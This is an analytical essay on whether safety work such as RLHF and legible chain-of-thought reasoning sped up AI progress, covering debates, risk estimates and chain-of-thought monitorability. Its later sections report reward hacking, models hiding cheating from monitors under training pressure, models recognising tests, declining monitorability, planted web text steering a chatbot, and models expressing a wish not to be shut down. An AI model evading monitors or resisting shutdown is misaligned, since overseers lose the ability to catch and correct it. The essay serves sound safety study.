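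Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their raters more closely and used larger models. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Longer summaries accounted for part of the advantage, about a third in a comparison of two larger models. The researchers said they were motivated partly by long-term safety, since the mistakes of more powerful systems would be subtler and more dangerous than a made-up fact in a summary. Their method also made a small model more useful for summarizing than a much larger one.

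### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Some of the team then applied the method to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. Its reinforcement learning stage took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They also saw the small loss in performance as good for safety, because developers might not adopt a method that made their models much worse. They thought working on real products also gave researchers quick feedback on which alignment techniques worked.

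OpenAI's first commercial InstructGPT models nevertheless used a simpler method. Contractors wrote good answers and rated the model's own answers, and the model learned to imitate the written answers and those rated 7 out of 7. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) describes how the models are related.

| Model | Starting point | What OpenAI added |
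|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | The original GPT-3, which predicts text |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Imitation of written and top-rated answers |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Training on text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Imitation of written and top-rated answers |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Further training for chat |

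Text-davinci-003 came out in late November 2022, a few days before ChatGPT. Ye and colleagues treat gpt-3.5-turbo as the ChatGPT model. RLHF was therefore only one of several improvements made to GPT-3 before ChatGPT. Few people outside OpenAI noticed the others. According to one account of the model names, the public didn't know that text-davinci-002 came from a newer base model until OpenAI published an index of its models.

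### Christiano's defence

Christiano argued that RLHF had little effect on AI companies' revenue when he worked on it, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious faults. In his view, as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone would develop it for commercial reasons. He expected safety research in general to add little to capabilities.

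He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public turns against them. Avoiding RLHF would also create an overhang, because people would underestimate the models for longer and then catch up abruptly.

In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that it accounted for a few tenths of a percent of progress in those years and shortened timelines by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover only his contribution, and the whole team's would be larger.

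One critic argued that the safety work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. In the second case, the harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. On the first, Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a better form, matters even if it was going to happen. His reply is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefits. If RLHF would have arrived a year later without him, the safety benefits and the acceleration both come from that year, so both are smaller than if no one else would have developed it.

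Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said defenders of RLHF had told him both that the work would happen anyway and that their own contribution was important because it might not. As he remembered it, Christiano had also argued that if a lack of RLHF were holding back sales, more people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka thought ChatGPT had shown this to be wrong.

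### How much was ChatGPT worth?

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He pointed out that many other things influenced investment, including GPT-3, GPT-4, good chips and the decisions of Google's leaders. If people credit each with a huge effect, he argued, the effects add up to far more than the total.

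The disagreement shrank when Habryka explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He estimated that investment varied from year to year by about half that amount, and that about half of the variation came from which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for only 8–20% of that.

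Christiano said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by $10 billion if the total was large enough to make that an increase of 2–5%. He also withdrew part of his objection about adding up causes. The variances of independent causes (the squares of their typical effects) add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

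Another commenter thought the total was far too high. If four technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI, at $300,000 per employee plus $600,000 per employee on equipment, each would need about 55,000 people working on it. He guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion. A smaller total doesn't help Christiano's side much, because either ChatGPT attracted less than $10 billion, or its $10 billion was a bigger share of the total and sped things up more.

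Christiano estimated that a lasting 2–5% increase in investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, and that a one-year increase would bring it less than a week closer. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more money for one year would save 1 to 2.6 weeks, and diminishing returns would reduce that. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

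Habryka argued that the money ChatGPT attracted was more dangerous than average because more of it would go directly towards building AGI, and he guessed a multiplier of three to five for this. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made a big difference to racing, and he expected the rise in investment to last. These considerations brought his estimate to 8–16 weeks. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by another 50% after the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

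These are estimates for the whole release, and only part of the effect belongs to RLHF.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment from ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Accepted as 2–5% of Habryka's total |
| Time lost because of the release | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Share due to RLHF | At least half | Small, with no figure |
| Time lost because of RLHF | At least 4–8 weeks | 1–3 days, if the share is 10% |

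The 10% is invented, but Christiano did say that ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead of using RLHF. The two estimates of the release's effect differ by a factor of two to sixteen. The estimates for RLHF differ by far more, so most of the disagreement is about what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF.

Habryka also worried about Google and Microsoft joining the race, because he thought they were less careful than the existing AGI companies and expected regulation to be harder with both of them committed. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, since huge companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't, and a sudden wave of impressive AI products might make the public want regulation. An estimate of the speedup in weeks doesn't account for either effect.

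### ChatGPT without RLHF

The closest thing to a test is a comparison of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, because OpenAI added RLHF between them. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Ye and colleagues ran both models on nine kinds of language task and found them comparable on most, but text-davinci-003 was worse at classifying sentiment and at recognising when two sentences mean the same thing. The result for recognising sentences with the same meaning is shaky, because they also list text-davinci-003 as the best model at that task when the prompt contains no examples.

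RLHF also made the model less robust on at least one task. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were both about 90% accurate at identifying opinions in restaurant reviews. When the testers changed the reviews to reverse the opinion being tested, accuracy fell to 69% for text-davinci-002 and 55% for text-davinci-003. On similar reviews of laptops, text-davinci-003 caught up with text-davinci-002 once the prompt contained a few examples.

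These tests support Christiano on general ability, but they are weak evidence of whether people would enjoy using the product. Ouyang and colleagues had found that people clearly preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation. One commenter had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and was unimpressed, then noticed a large improvement on the day ChatGPT came out. But RLHF was not the only difference between the models. ChatGPT also seemed to keep track of longer conversations, probably for unrelated reasons, and OpenAI may have changed the training data for text-davinci-003 too.

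Treating text-davinci-002 as ChatGPT without RLHF has a more basic problem. People had rated its training examples, so it also learned from human feedback, only without reinforcement learning. Some researchers use the term RLHF broadly enough to include this. The comparison therefore measures only what the last step added, and the whole effort to train models on human judgements may have contributed much more. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, the original GPT-3 stopped giving usable answers on most of the tests. A chatbot with that fault would not have attracted 100 million users. But companies had commercial reasons to train models to follow instructions, and researchers elsewhere were already doing so with large collections of standard language tasks.

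Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for hostile replies soon after its release in February 2023. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as evidence that the next best method didn't yield a commercially viable product. But it was only a guess, and Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Users could steer its replies by planting text on the web for its search function to find. Sydney also repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not, which suggests that Microsoft's training was poor. Still, Sydney is a reminder that average scores on ordinary tests don't show how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. A company afraid of embarrassment cares most about the worst replies, and RLHF may have helped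 more with those than with the typical reply.

Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, is evidence for the opposite view. It was popular and seemed to rely on prompts and on training with examples of role-play. But the commenter who mentioned it added that the company might have used RLHF on its underlying models, so this evidence is inconclusive too.

There is better evidence on whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that no other company except Anthropic, whose founders came largely from OpenAI, had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. OpenAI had published its summarisation results in September 2020 and the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, so rivals had had time to copy the method. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would obviously have used RLHF or something equally good. Schulman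 was the lead author of the paper that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm used in InstructGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety and might have held back if people had warned him of the commercial effects.

The early papers weaken Habryka's argument. Ziegler and colleagues noted that a separate team, Böhm and colleagues, had at the same time trained a reward model for summaries on human ratings and optimised a summariser against it. They also cited experiments by others that used human ratings to train dialogue and translation systems. So the basic idea would probably have reached language models without OpenAI's safety team. But these projects were small, and turning a research paper into a reliable product takes much more work. The safety team probably brought that product forward by months, though several years is less plausible. ChatGPT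 might still have appeared on nearly the same date with the simpler training, but with more embarrassing replies.

### The models that RLHF needed

The largest side effect of RLHF research may have been the scaling up of language models. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2017 paper at OpenAI, said the reason for scaling up was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Another founder, Chris Olah, added that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work partly because its members thought forecasting AI trends would help people take them and their concerns seriously.

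If so, RLHF deserves some of the credit for GPT-3, which did more than any fine-tuning method to persuade companies to spend heavily on language models. Habryka himself thought that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had affected investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Christiano agreed that the involvement of safety-motivated people in training language models was a better argument for harm than RLHF. He rejected the stronger claim that GPT began as an alignment project, because Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design GPT uses, and Alec Radford at OpenAI introduced its training method for reasons unrelated to alignment.

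Amodei was recalling events from several years earlier, and he had reason to present the work as safety research. OpenAI also had commercial and scientific reasons to train larger models. But his remark shows why a side effect can be hard to bound. An estimate that counts only what RLHF added to ChatGPT leaves out the work people did to make RLHF possible.

### Did the benefits come?

Christiano's main hope was that basic RLHF would let researchers move on to harder problems, and this partly happened. By 2021 OpenAI researchers had used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books, a task whose results people struggle to check directly. OpenAI's safety team later trained models to write critiques that help people find faults in a model's output, a step towards debate.

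But the timing was worse than he had expected. He admitted that most follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had thought debate and related methods would become interesting with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. In his view, the best argument against the impact of his work was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models. This considerably weakens the case for starting early, because researchers get less in return for the acceleration if they can't build on a method until years later.

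RLHF did produce concrete failures to study. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false assumptions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged too much on simple questions, which they suspected was partly because they had told raters to reward humility. When a prompt asked for toxic text, it produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As with the copied summaries of 2019, the model learned what raters reward instead of what they need.

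Some critics think RLHF makes deeper problems harder to see, because it teaches a model to avoid answers that look bad but doesn't correct bad answers that look good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or have weak judges supervise a model while stronger ones check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. This is a fair answer about laboratory research, but it is less reassuring about companies, which may stop looking for deeper problems once their products behave well.

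Critics also argued that RLHF is less safe than imitation. A model that imitates people shouldn't deliberately do things that no person would do, whereas a model that seeks high ratings may find harmful ways to get them. An Anthropic study found that models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down, which some commenters took as a sign that RLHF makes models more agent-like. Others pointed out that the study had found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF. Christiano suspected that the difference in risk between equally useful models was small, and said that only experiments could settle the question. If RLHF does carry special risks, he thought it better to understand them than to hope that nobody would try it.

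He conceded that it would be a powerful objection if training on human judgements could not work for systems much more capable than people. Most of the benefits he claimed would then not be real, and the lost days would have achieved little. He thought the approach might well work, at least until AI systems had transformed alignment research. By 2022 even some people who defended the early work thought that safety researchers should spend little further time refining plain human feedback and should move on to methods that help people judge what they can't judge alone.

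## Legible reasoning and language-model agents as a safer design

RLHF made chatbots behave better, but it didn't make it easier to see how they reach their answers. In this version of the safer-paradigm argument, a capability side effect could be more beneficial if it drew developers towards a design whose reasoning people can read, because the capability gain would itself improve safety.

Let *q* be the probability that the first very dangerous AI systems will be readable, *r* the risk of catastrophe if they are, and *R* the risk if they aren't. The total risk is

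*qr* + (1 − *q*)*R*.

Research that raises *q* by Δ*q* lowers the risk by Δ*q*(*R* − *r*). With the invented values *R* = 10% and *r* = 2%, raising *q* by five percentage points lowers the risk by 0.4 points. If each month of lost preparation time adds 0.2 points, the research lowers risk overall as long as it brings dangerous systems less than two months closer. The argument therefore depends on how much safer the readable design is and on whether the research changes which design developers choose.

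### Christiano's case for language-model agents

In 2023 the main candidate for a readable design was the language-model agent, such as AutoGPT. The program around the model, called scaffolding, gives the model a goal in words, writes the prompts, stores notes and runs tools. In his essay on sharing information about capabilities, Christiano argued that it is safer to get a given level of capability from good scaffolding than from a larger model.

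One reason was that people can understand each step the agent takes. The model proposes what a person would probably think sensible, and the scaffolding passes on its proposals in ordinary language. Nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score, so the system has less opportunity for reward hacking. Christiano thought such agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking.

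He also expected developers to need weaker models. For example, suppose that a system's capability is the strength of its model multiplied by the quality of its scaffolding, and that systems become useful for alignment research at a capability of 100. Doubling the quality of the scaffolding from 1 to 2 then halves the model strength needed, from 100 to 50. He worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. He thought it less likely when people design the connections between a system's parts than when training shapes the whole system at once.

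This comparison holds capability fixed, but a company with a model of strength 100 can put it into the better scaffolding and reach 200. Better scaffolding also lets developers reach 100 sooner. Christiano guessed that about half of the time lost to this speed-up would be regained later, which left him only tentatively in favour.

Christiano's longer-term plan was to let a model reason in text and split hard problems into parts, then train it to produce the improved results directly. Training would reward each action based on an overseer's judgement of it, not on what happened afterwards. An overseer who couldn't follow a plan wouldn't approve it, however well it might have worked. He thought this was about as safe as training a model to imitate people and more likely to remain competitive.

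### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's numbers

In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a stronger claim, with figures, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their examples include the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town. Each has a file of sentences recording its goals, observations and plans, and a language model reads the important ones to decide what the character does next. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was discussing his chances.

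They argue that this design eases three problems. One is the difficulty of writing a suitable reward, which also motivated RLHF. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to flip the brick upside down. A developer can instead tell a language-model agent to put the red brick on the blue one.

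Another problem is that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys, and when they moved it to a world with many keys, it collected keys for their own sake. A language-model agent can read that keys are only for opening chests. The third problem is that people can't read a neural network's reasons, but they can read a language-model agent's plans in its files.

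To estimate the effect on risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from four probabilities given by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Each is conditional on AGI existing and on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than similar ones that might | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
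| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The reductions are judgements the authors chose to illustrate their argument, not estimates from data. They also combine how safe language-model agents are with how likely developers are to use them, which hides a demanding assumption. If language-model agents carried no risk and all other designs carried Carlsmith's risk of about 10%, reducing the total to 1.9% would require at least an 81% chance that the systems that matter are language-model agents. Reducing it to 0.05% would require at least a 99.5% chance.

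Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected developers to adopt language-model agents because they were more capable and easier to use and explain to customers. They also admitted that these agents might do badly on tasks that need practice, and that companies would then put more money into reinforcement learning. A reader of the forum version of their paper asked whether such agents would be too slow to compete.

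A separate objection is that an agent that reliably does what its user asks is also more useful to a user who wants to cause harm. When a critic named Yum made this argument, Kirk-Giannini replied that the original paper was about people losing control of AI. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means that the table's figures leave out part of the net effect.

### Making the safe design perform better

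Google DeepMind adopted a more cautious version of the idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out the company's research plan and discussed designs that make a system safer but slower, more expensive or less capable. It recommended research that expands the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Researchers can do this by making a high-performing design safer or a safe design perform better. The paper's example of the second approach is the reasoning model, whose chain of thought improves its performance and makes it easier to oversee.

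This advice departs from the rule against general capability gains, because the capability gain is the purpose of the work. It might still be right. Suppose a readable design scores 90 on the tasks that customers care about, an opaque design scores 100, and developers choose the higher score. Research that raises the readable design to 105 would lead developers to switch to it, while raising the best available score by only five points. But if the opaque design reaches 110 a year later, developers would switch back, and the research would have led them to use readable systems for one year.

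Shah and colleagues noted that reasoning in a form people can't read might perform much better. They wanted developers to measure, on realistic tasks, how much safety legible reasoning adds and how much performance it loses before choosing between the two.

They also discussed a method close to Christiano's plan. An agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program can learn to write tests that are easy to pass if training rewards the whole sequence. Other DeepMind researchers instead limited each reward to a short stretch of work and added an overseer's approval of that stretch. An overseer has no reason to approve weak tests, even if they don't notice how the agent might exploit them. In experiments with language-model agents, this prevented reward hacking that takes several steps. However, a crude version could leave agents unable to make long plans.

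### Habryka's forecast

Oliver Habryka agreed in 2023 that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, but he rejected the argument that progress on agents was good for safety. He thought AutoGPT didn't work, and he knew of hardly any task where splitting the work across separate model calls worked better than writing one good prompt. Another commenter replied with Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft well and got worse when its designers removed parts of its scaffolding. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that scaffolding mattered mostly to people outside the AI companies, who couldn't train the models themselves.

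Habryka expected the companies to use reinforcement learning on complicated, game-like tasks because it was the fastest way to get a capable agent. The agent would learn to plan inside the network, and its written reasoning would become a less faithful account of how it reached its answers. He called this one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people want to align it.

Christiano offered to bet on the opposite. He predicted a growing gap between what models could do immediately and what they could do by reasoning in text or using tools. He guessed that training agents end to end would improve them only marginally, probably by less than RLHF had. He also thought that agents trained this way would keep writing steps that people could at least superficially follow. Both men agreed that, for a question of any fixed difficulty, better models would eventually answer without needing to write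 anything down.

An EA Forum writer explained that people can read an agent's goal and plan if the scaffolding supplies them. But if training has selected the model for achieving results, the model may already contain goals and plans of its own, and adding scaffolding produces readable text without showing that the text is complete. The same writer worried about Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods relying on more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods relying on human design. This pattern suggests that companies will replace scaffolding built by people.

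### From a prompt to a training method

Readable reasoning began with chain-of-thought prompting, a way of using existing models. According to Christiano, people inside OpenAI had discussed it before the company trained GPT-3, so the AI Dungeon players were not the first to think of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) credits its discovery to Reynolds and McDonell in 2021 and to two teams in 2022, one of which, led by Kojima, used the prompt "Let's think step by step". The resulting text was still ordinary model output, which training had already pushed towards looking helpful and harmless, so it was weak evidence of anything a user might dislike.

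Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek and others soon built, changed this. Developers train these models to write long chains of thought before they answer or act. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards a correct final result, regardless of the reasoning that led to it, so the reasoning can include things that training would have discouraged in an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

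Developers also trained agents this way on tasks with many steps. Shah and colleagues describe experiments by Baker's team in which a second AI system read agents' chains of thought during training. Agents that were reward hacking often wrote openly about exploiting the task, and a monitor that read this reasoning caught significantly more cheating than one that saw only the agents' actions. Korbak and colleagues give examples of such writing, including "Let's hack" and an agent's explanation that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website.

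Companies did turn to end-to-end reinforcement learning, as Habryka had predicted, but at first it produced much longer reasoning that people could read, as Christiano had predicted. This reasoning was useful to safety researchers in ways that neither of them had emphasised. It can show that a model has recognised that it is being tested, or that a fault in the testing software has ruined a result.

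### Why hard problems force reasoning into the open

The 2025 paper on monitorability, whose more than 40 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons to expect readable reasoning. Models may tend to reason in text, though training could change this tendency. On sufficiently hard tasks, they need to reason in text.

The reason lies in the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. It passes information up through a fixed stack of layers and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A result that emerges at the top can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Suppose a task needs *D* steps that must happen in sequence, and the model can perform at most *k* of them for each token it writes. It then has to write at least

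*D*/*k*

tokens. With *D* = 1,000 and *k* = 50, that is 20 tokens. If a better model has *k* = 200, the minimum falls to five. A task with 150 steps needs three tokens from the older model, but the better one can do it all while producing a single token of the answer.

These numbers are invented, and real models need far more text than the minimum. But the formula explains why both sides in 2023 could agree about questions of fixed difficulty while disagreeing about the future. As *k* rises, easy tasks stop requiring written reasoning, while the hardest still do. For safety, it matters whether the dangerous tasks are among the hardest. Korbak and colleagues think many are, especially those involving planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they expect some harmful actions to need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important work.

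The formula also separates two kinds of capability gain. Better prompts, better scaffolding and training a model to reason for longer all work through the text it writes, so they make readable systems more useful without raising *k*. A gain that lets a network do more before it writes anything raises *k* and shrinks the set of tasks that people can monitor. Safety researchers who defend a side effect on the grounds of legibility should therefore say which kind it is. A gain in a model's general intelligence may well include both.

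Even when a model needs to reason in text, the text might contain only the harmless parts of a plan, or use words in ways that people don't understand. Korbak and colleagues rely on the fact that models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.

### What training does to the reasoning

This property is difficult to measure. Researchers had mostly tested faithfulness, often by changing a prompt or a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changed. These tests usually involve simple questions that models may be able to answer without written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed an approach that takes fewer resources, in which another language model grades how easy the reasoning is to follow and how much of the reasoning behind the answer it covers. This can reveal a gradual drift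 into unreadable text, but it can't rule out that a clear and apparently complete explanation leaves out what produced the answer.

Korbak and colleagues described several pressures that could make reasoning less readable. With RLHF, nearly all the training signal came from text that people had written or judged. Training on results removes that influence, and earlier experiments had found that models trained this way could drift away from ordinary English. Developers may also directly reward short or inoffensive reasoning. If they show the reasoning to customers, they have a commercial motive to make it look respectable, which is why Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing it.

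Some of the pressure comes from safety work. A developer who uses a monitor to catch cheating might be tempted to penalise the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Shah and colleagues warn that this could teach the model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Even using the monitor only to find and repair faulty training tasks may, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating doesn't show in their reasoning.

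This also affects Christiano's plan, in which an overseer supervises the process by rewarding good steps instead of good results. If that supervision covers the chain of thought, it directly shapes the text that monitors need to read. Korbak and colleagues thought that process supervision might still improve alignment by enough to justify some loss of monitorability. Researchers who wanted legible agents in 2023 can therefore disagree with researchers who now want to protect chains of thought, because the first group wants to train the reasoning to be good and the second worries that training it would make it less honest.

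New network designs are the remaining threat. Researchers have built models that carry out many steps in their activations without putting them into words. Such a model has a very large *k* even if nobody trains it to hide anything.

### GPT-6 Astra

For a while the evidence was encouraging. Early in 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chains of thought. Pulse Augur's news summary, *OpenAI finds frontier models struggle to hide reasoning from monitors*, described this as a reassuring safeguard. A model that can't easily control its written reasoning probably can't easily keep incriminating parts out of it.

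Then in September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, which is also less likely to contain incriminating information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* pointed out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped write the 2025 paper that called monitorability fragile.

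OpenAI gave reasons not to overinterpret the decline. The findings came mostly from adversarial tests in which testers told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so its reasoning should remain visible on tasks that require writing out a lot of it. OpenAI also reported that Astra followed security and safety restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

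That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and what share of the misbehaviour a monitor catches. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor caught half as large a share, Astra would get half as many flags. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary on the release, makes a similar objection to the parts of OpenAI's evidence that depend on reading the chain of thought. The decline in monitorability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's monitors also see what the model does. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and now speaks for OpenAI's work on monitoring, said that monitors with access to both the chain of thought and the model's actions still work reliably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, didn't manage to complete its own tests of Astra's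 monitorability as an agent.

Korbak attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to training pressure on the reasoning or changes in the network's design. On this account, *k* in the formula has risen because the model is better at everything. The commentary accepts this as part of the explanation but doubts that it is all of it. The decline was larger than the earlier trend suggested, and apparently nobody had predicted it. OpenAI's paper from earlier in the year had found that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning, yet control rose as the company did more of it.

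Astra also uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which passes information through the same layers more than once before the model writes the next token. This raises *k* by design. OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability so far is minimal. Another possible cause is that Astra's training text now contains many accounts of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

None of these explanations is well established, but they lead to different forecasts. If the cause is a design choice or a training mistake, OpenAI can reverse it. If it is intelligence, every company will face the same problem as its models improve, and general progress will gradually erode the advantage of readable reasoning. That would weaken the safer-paradigm argument, because even a side effect that worked through the text would be competing against progress in the rest of the field.

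### How the forecasts did

| Forecast from 2023 | Made by | Evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models will gain more and more from reasoning in text | Christiano | Largely right, since reasoning models depend on it, though newer models also do more without it |
| End-to-end training will improve agents only marginally | Christiano | Wrong |
| Agents trained end to end will still write steps people can follow | Christiano | Right so far |
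| Companies will rely on reinforcement learning in complicated environments | Habryka | Right |
| The resulting agents will be hard to audit | Habryka | Too pessimistic at first, less so since Astra |
| Written reasoning will become less faithful as models improve | Habryka | Supported by the fall in monitorability, which is a related but different property |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper has held up less well than either forecast. Today's agents still loosely fit the paper's definition, because they repeatedly call a language model and keep their plans in words. But its safety argument depends on the model having little reason to mislead and not knowing that its output controls an agent. Developers now train models to act as agents and reward them for results, which brings back the problem of writing a reward that captures what people want. Korbak and colleagues also report that models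 sometimes recognise when researchers are testing them.

Chains of thought can be misleading. In experiments by Turpin's team, hints in a prompt changed models' answers, and the models wrote justifications that never mentioned the hints. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and said they had been unable to reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Their reply doesn't address bias that comes from training.

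### Did safety research buy the legibility?

Legible reasoning in language models mostly did not come from safety research. Gamers and researchers found chain-of-thought prompting because it made models better at hard problems, and companies built reasoning models for the same reason. The reasoning was readable because the models had learned from human writing and because transformers can't do long calculations without writing out intermediate steps. Christiano had sketched similar agents in 2015 and 2016, but there is no evidence that companies got the idea from him, and he doubted that any one discoverer mattered much.

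In the notation at the start of the section, safety research changed *q* very little, so it deserves little credit for readable reasoning and little blame for the acceleration that chain of thought caused. The most plausible exception is RLHF, which gave OpenAI several years of experience in applying reinforcement learning to language models. That experience may have led to reasoning models sooner, though nobody seems to have estimated how much sooner, and rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't require the human ratings used in RLHF.

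Safety researchers contributed more clearly to the use and protection of legible reasoning. They showed that monitors could catch cheating by reading it, and they urged developers not to train directly on it. That work resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's model B, because it adds safety without adding general capability, and may even reduce it. It was also useful in practice when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026, and OpenAI used their chains of thought to investigate.

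Whether developers will continue to protect readable reasoning depends on their incentives. Korbak and colleagues suggested that a developer whose model became less monitorable during training might go back to an earlier version. OpenAI instead released Astra, published its results, and monitors everything the model does with tools. The company still describes preserving monitorability as a "core goal" of its research, and says it also needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. If opaque reasoning turns out to perform much better, any company that refuses to use it will fall behind a rival that does, and the commentary on Astra calls for rules to prevent this race to the bottom.

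This makes DeepMind's advice more relevant now than when readable reasoning was the obvious commercial choice. Improving the readable design couldn't change many decisions while companies were choosing it anyway. If they come close to abandoning it, a modest improvement could raise *q* by much more than before, and the same amount of acceleration would bring more safety.

It is hard to keep the improvement inside the readable design. If researchers find a way for a model to solve harder problems by reasoning in text for longer, a developer can use its solutions to train the next model to reach the same answers with less writing. Christiano's own plan included this step because he expected a system that always reasoned at length to be uncompetitive. He relied on overseers having understood the steps the new model learned from. Monitoring the finished model gives less protection, because each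 round of this training moves some of the reasoning out of the text and into the network.

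## What the record of investment and progress says about overhangs

In his payback argument, Christiano predicted that 2023's rush of spending would speed up AI at first, and that the wait for more chips and new factories would slow it in later years. He thought the previous ten years of AI strongly supported this pattern, and he disagreed with people who said that early momentum carries forward. If he was right, rising costs, shortages and slower progress should have followed the heavy investment. If early gains instead mainly attract more money and talent, progress should have held steady or sped up.

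### Three kinds of overhang

The word "overhang" refers to three kinds of unused resources, which run out in different ways. A hardware overhang is computing power that companies own or could easily buy but don't use for AI. A software overhang is better methods that would get more capability out of the same computing power if somebody found or adopted them. Unused abilities are things an existing model could do if someone prompted it, trained it or gave it tools in the right way. GPT-3 had many of these in 2020, and OpenAI drew some out with InstructGPT two years later.

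A rough formula puts them together:

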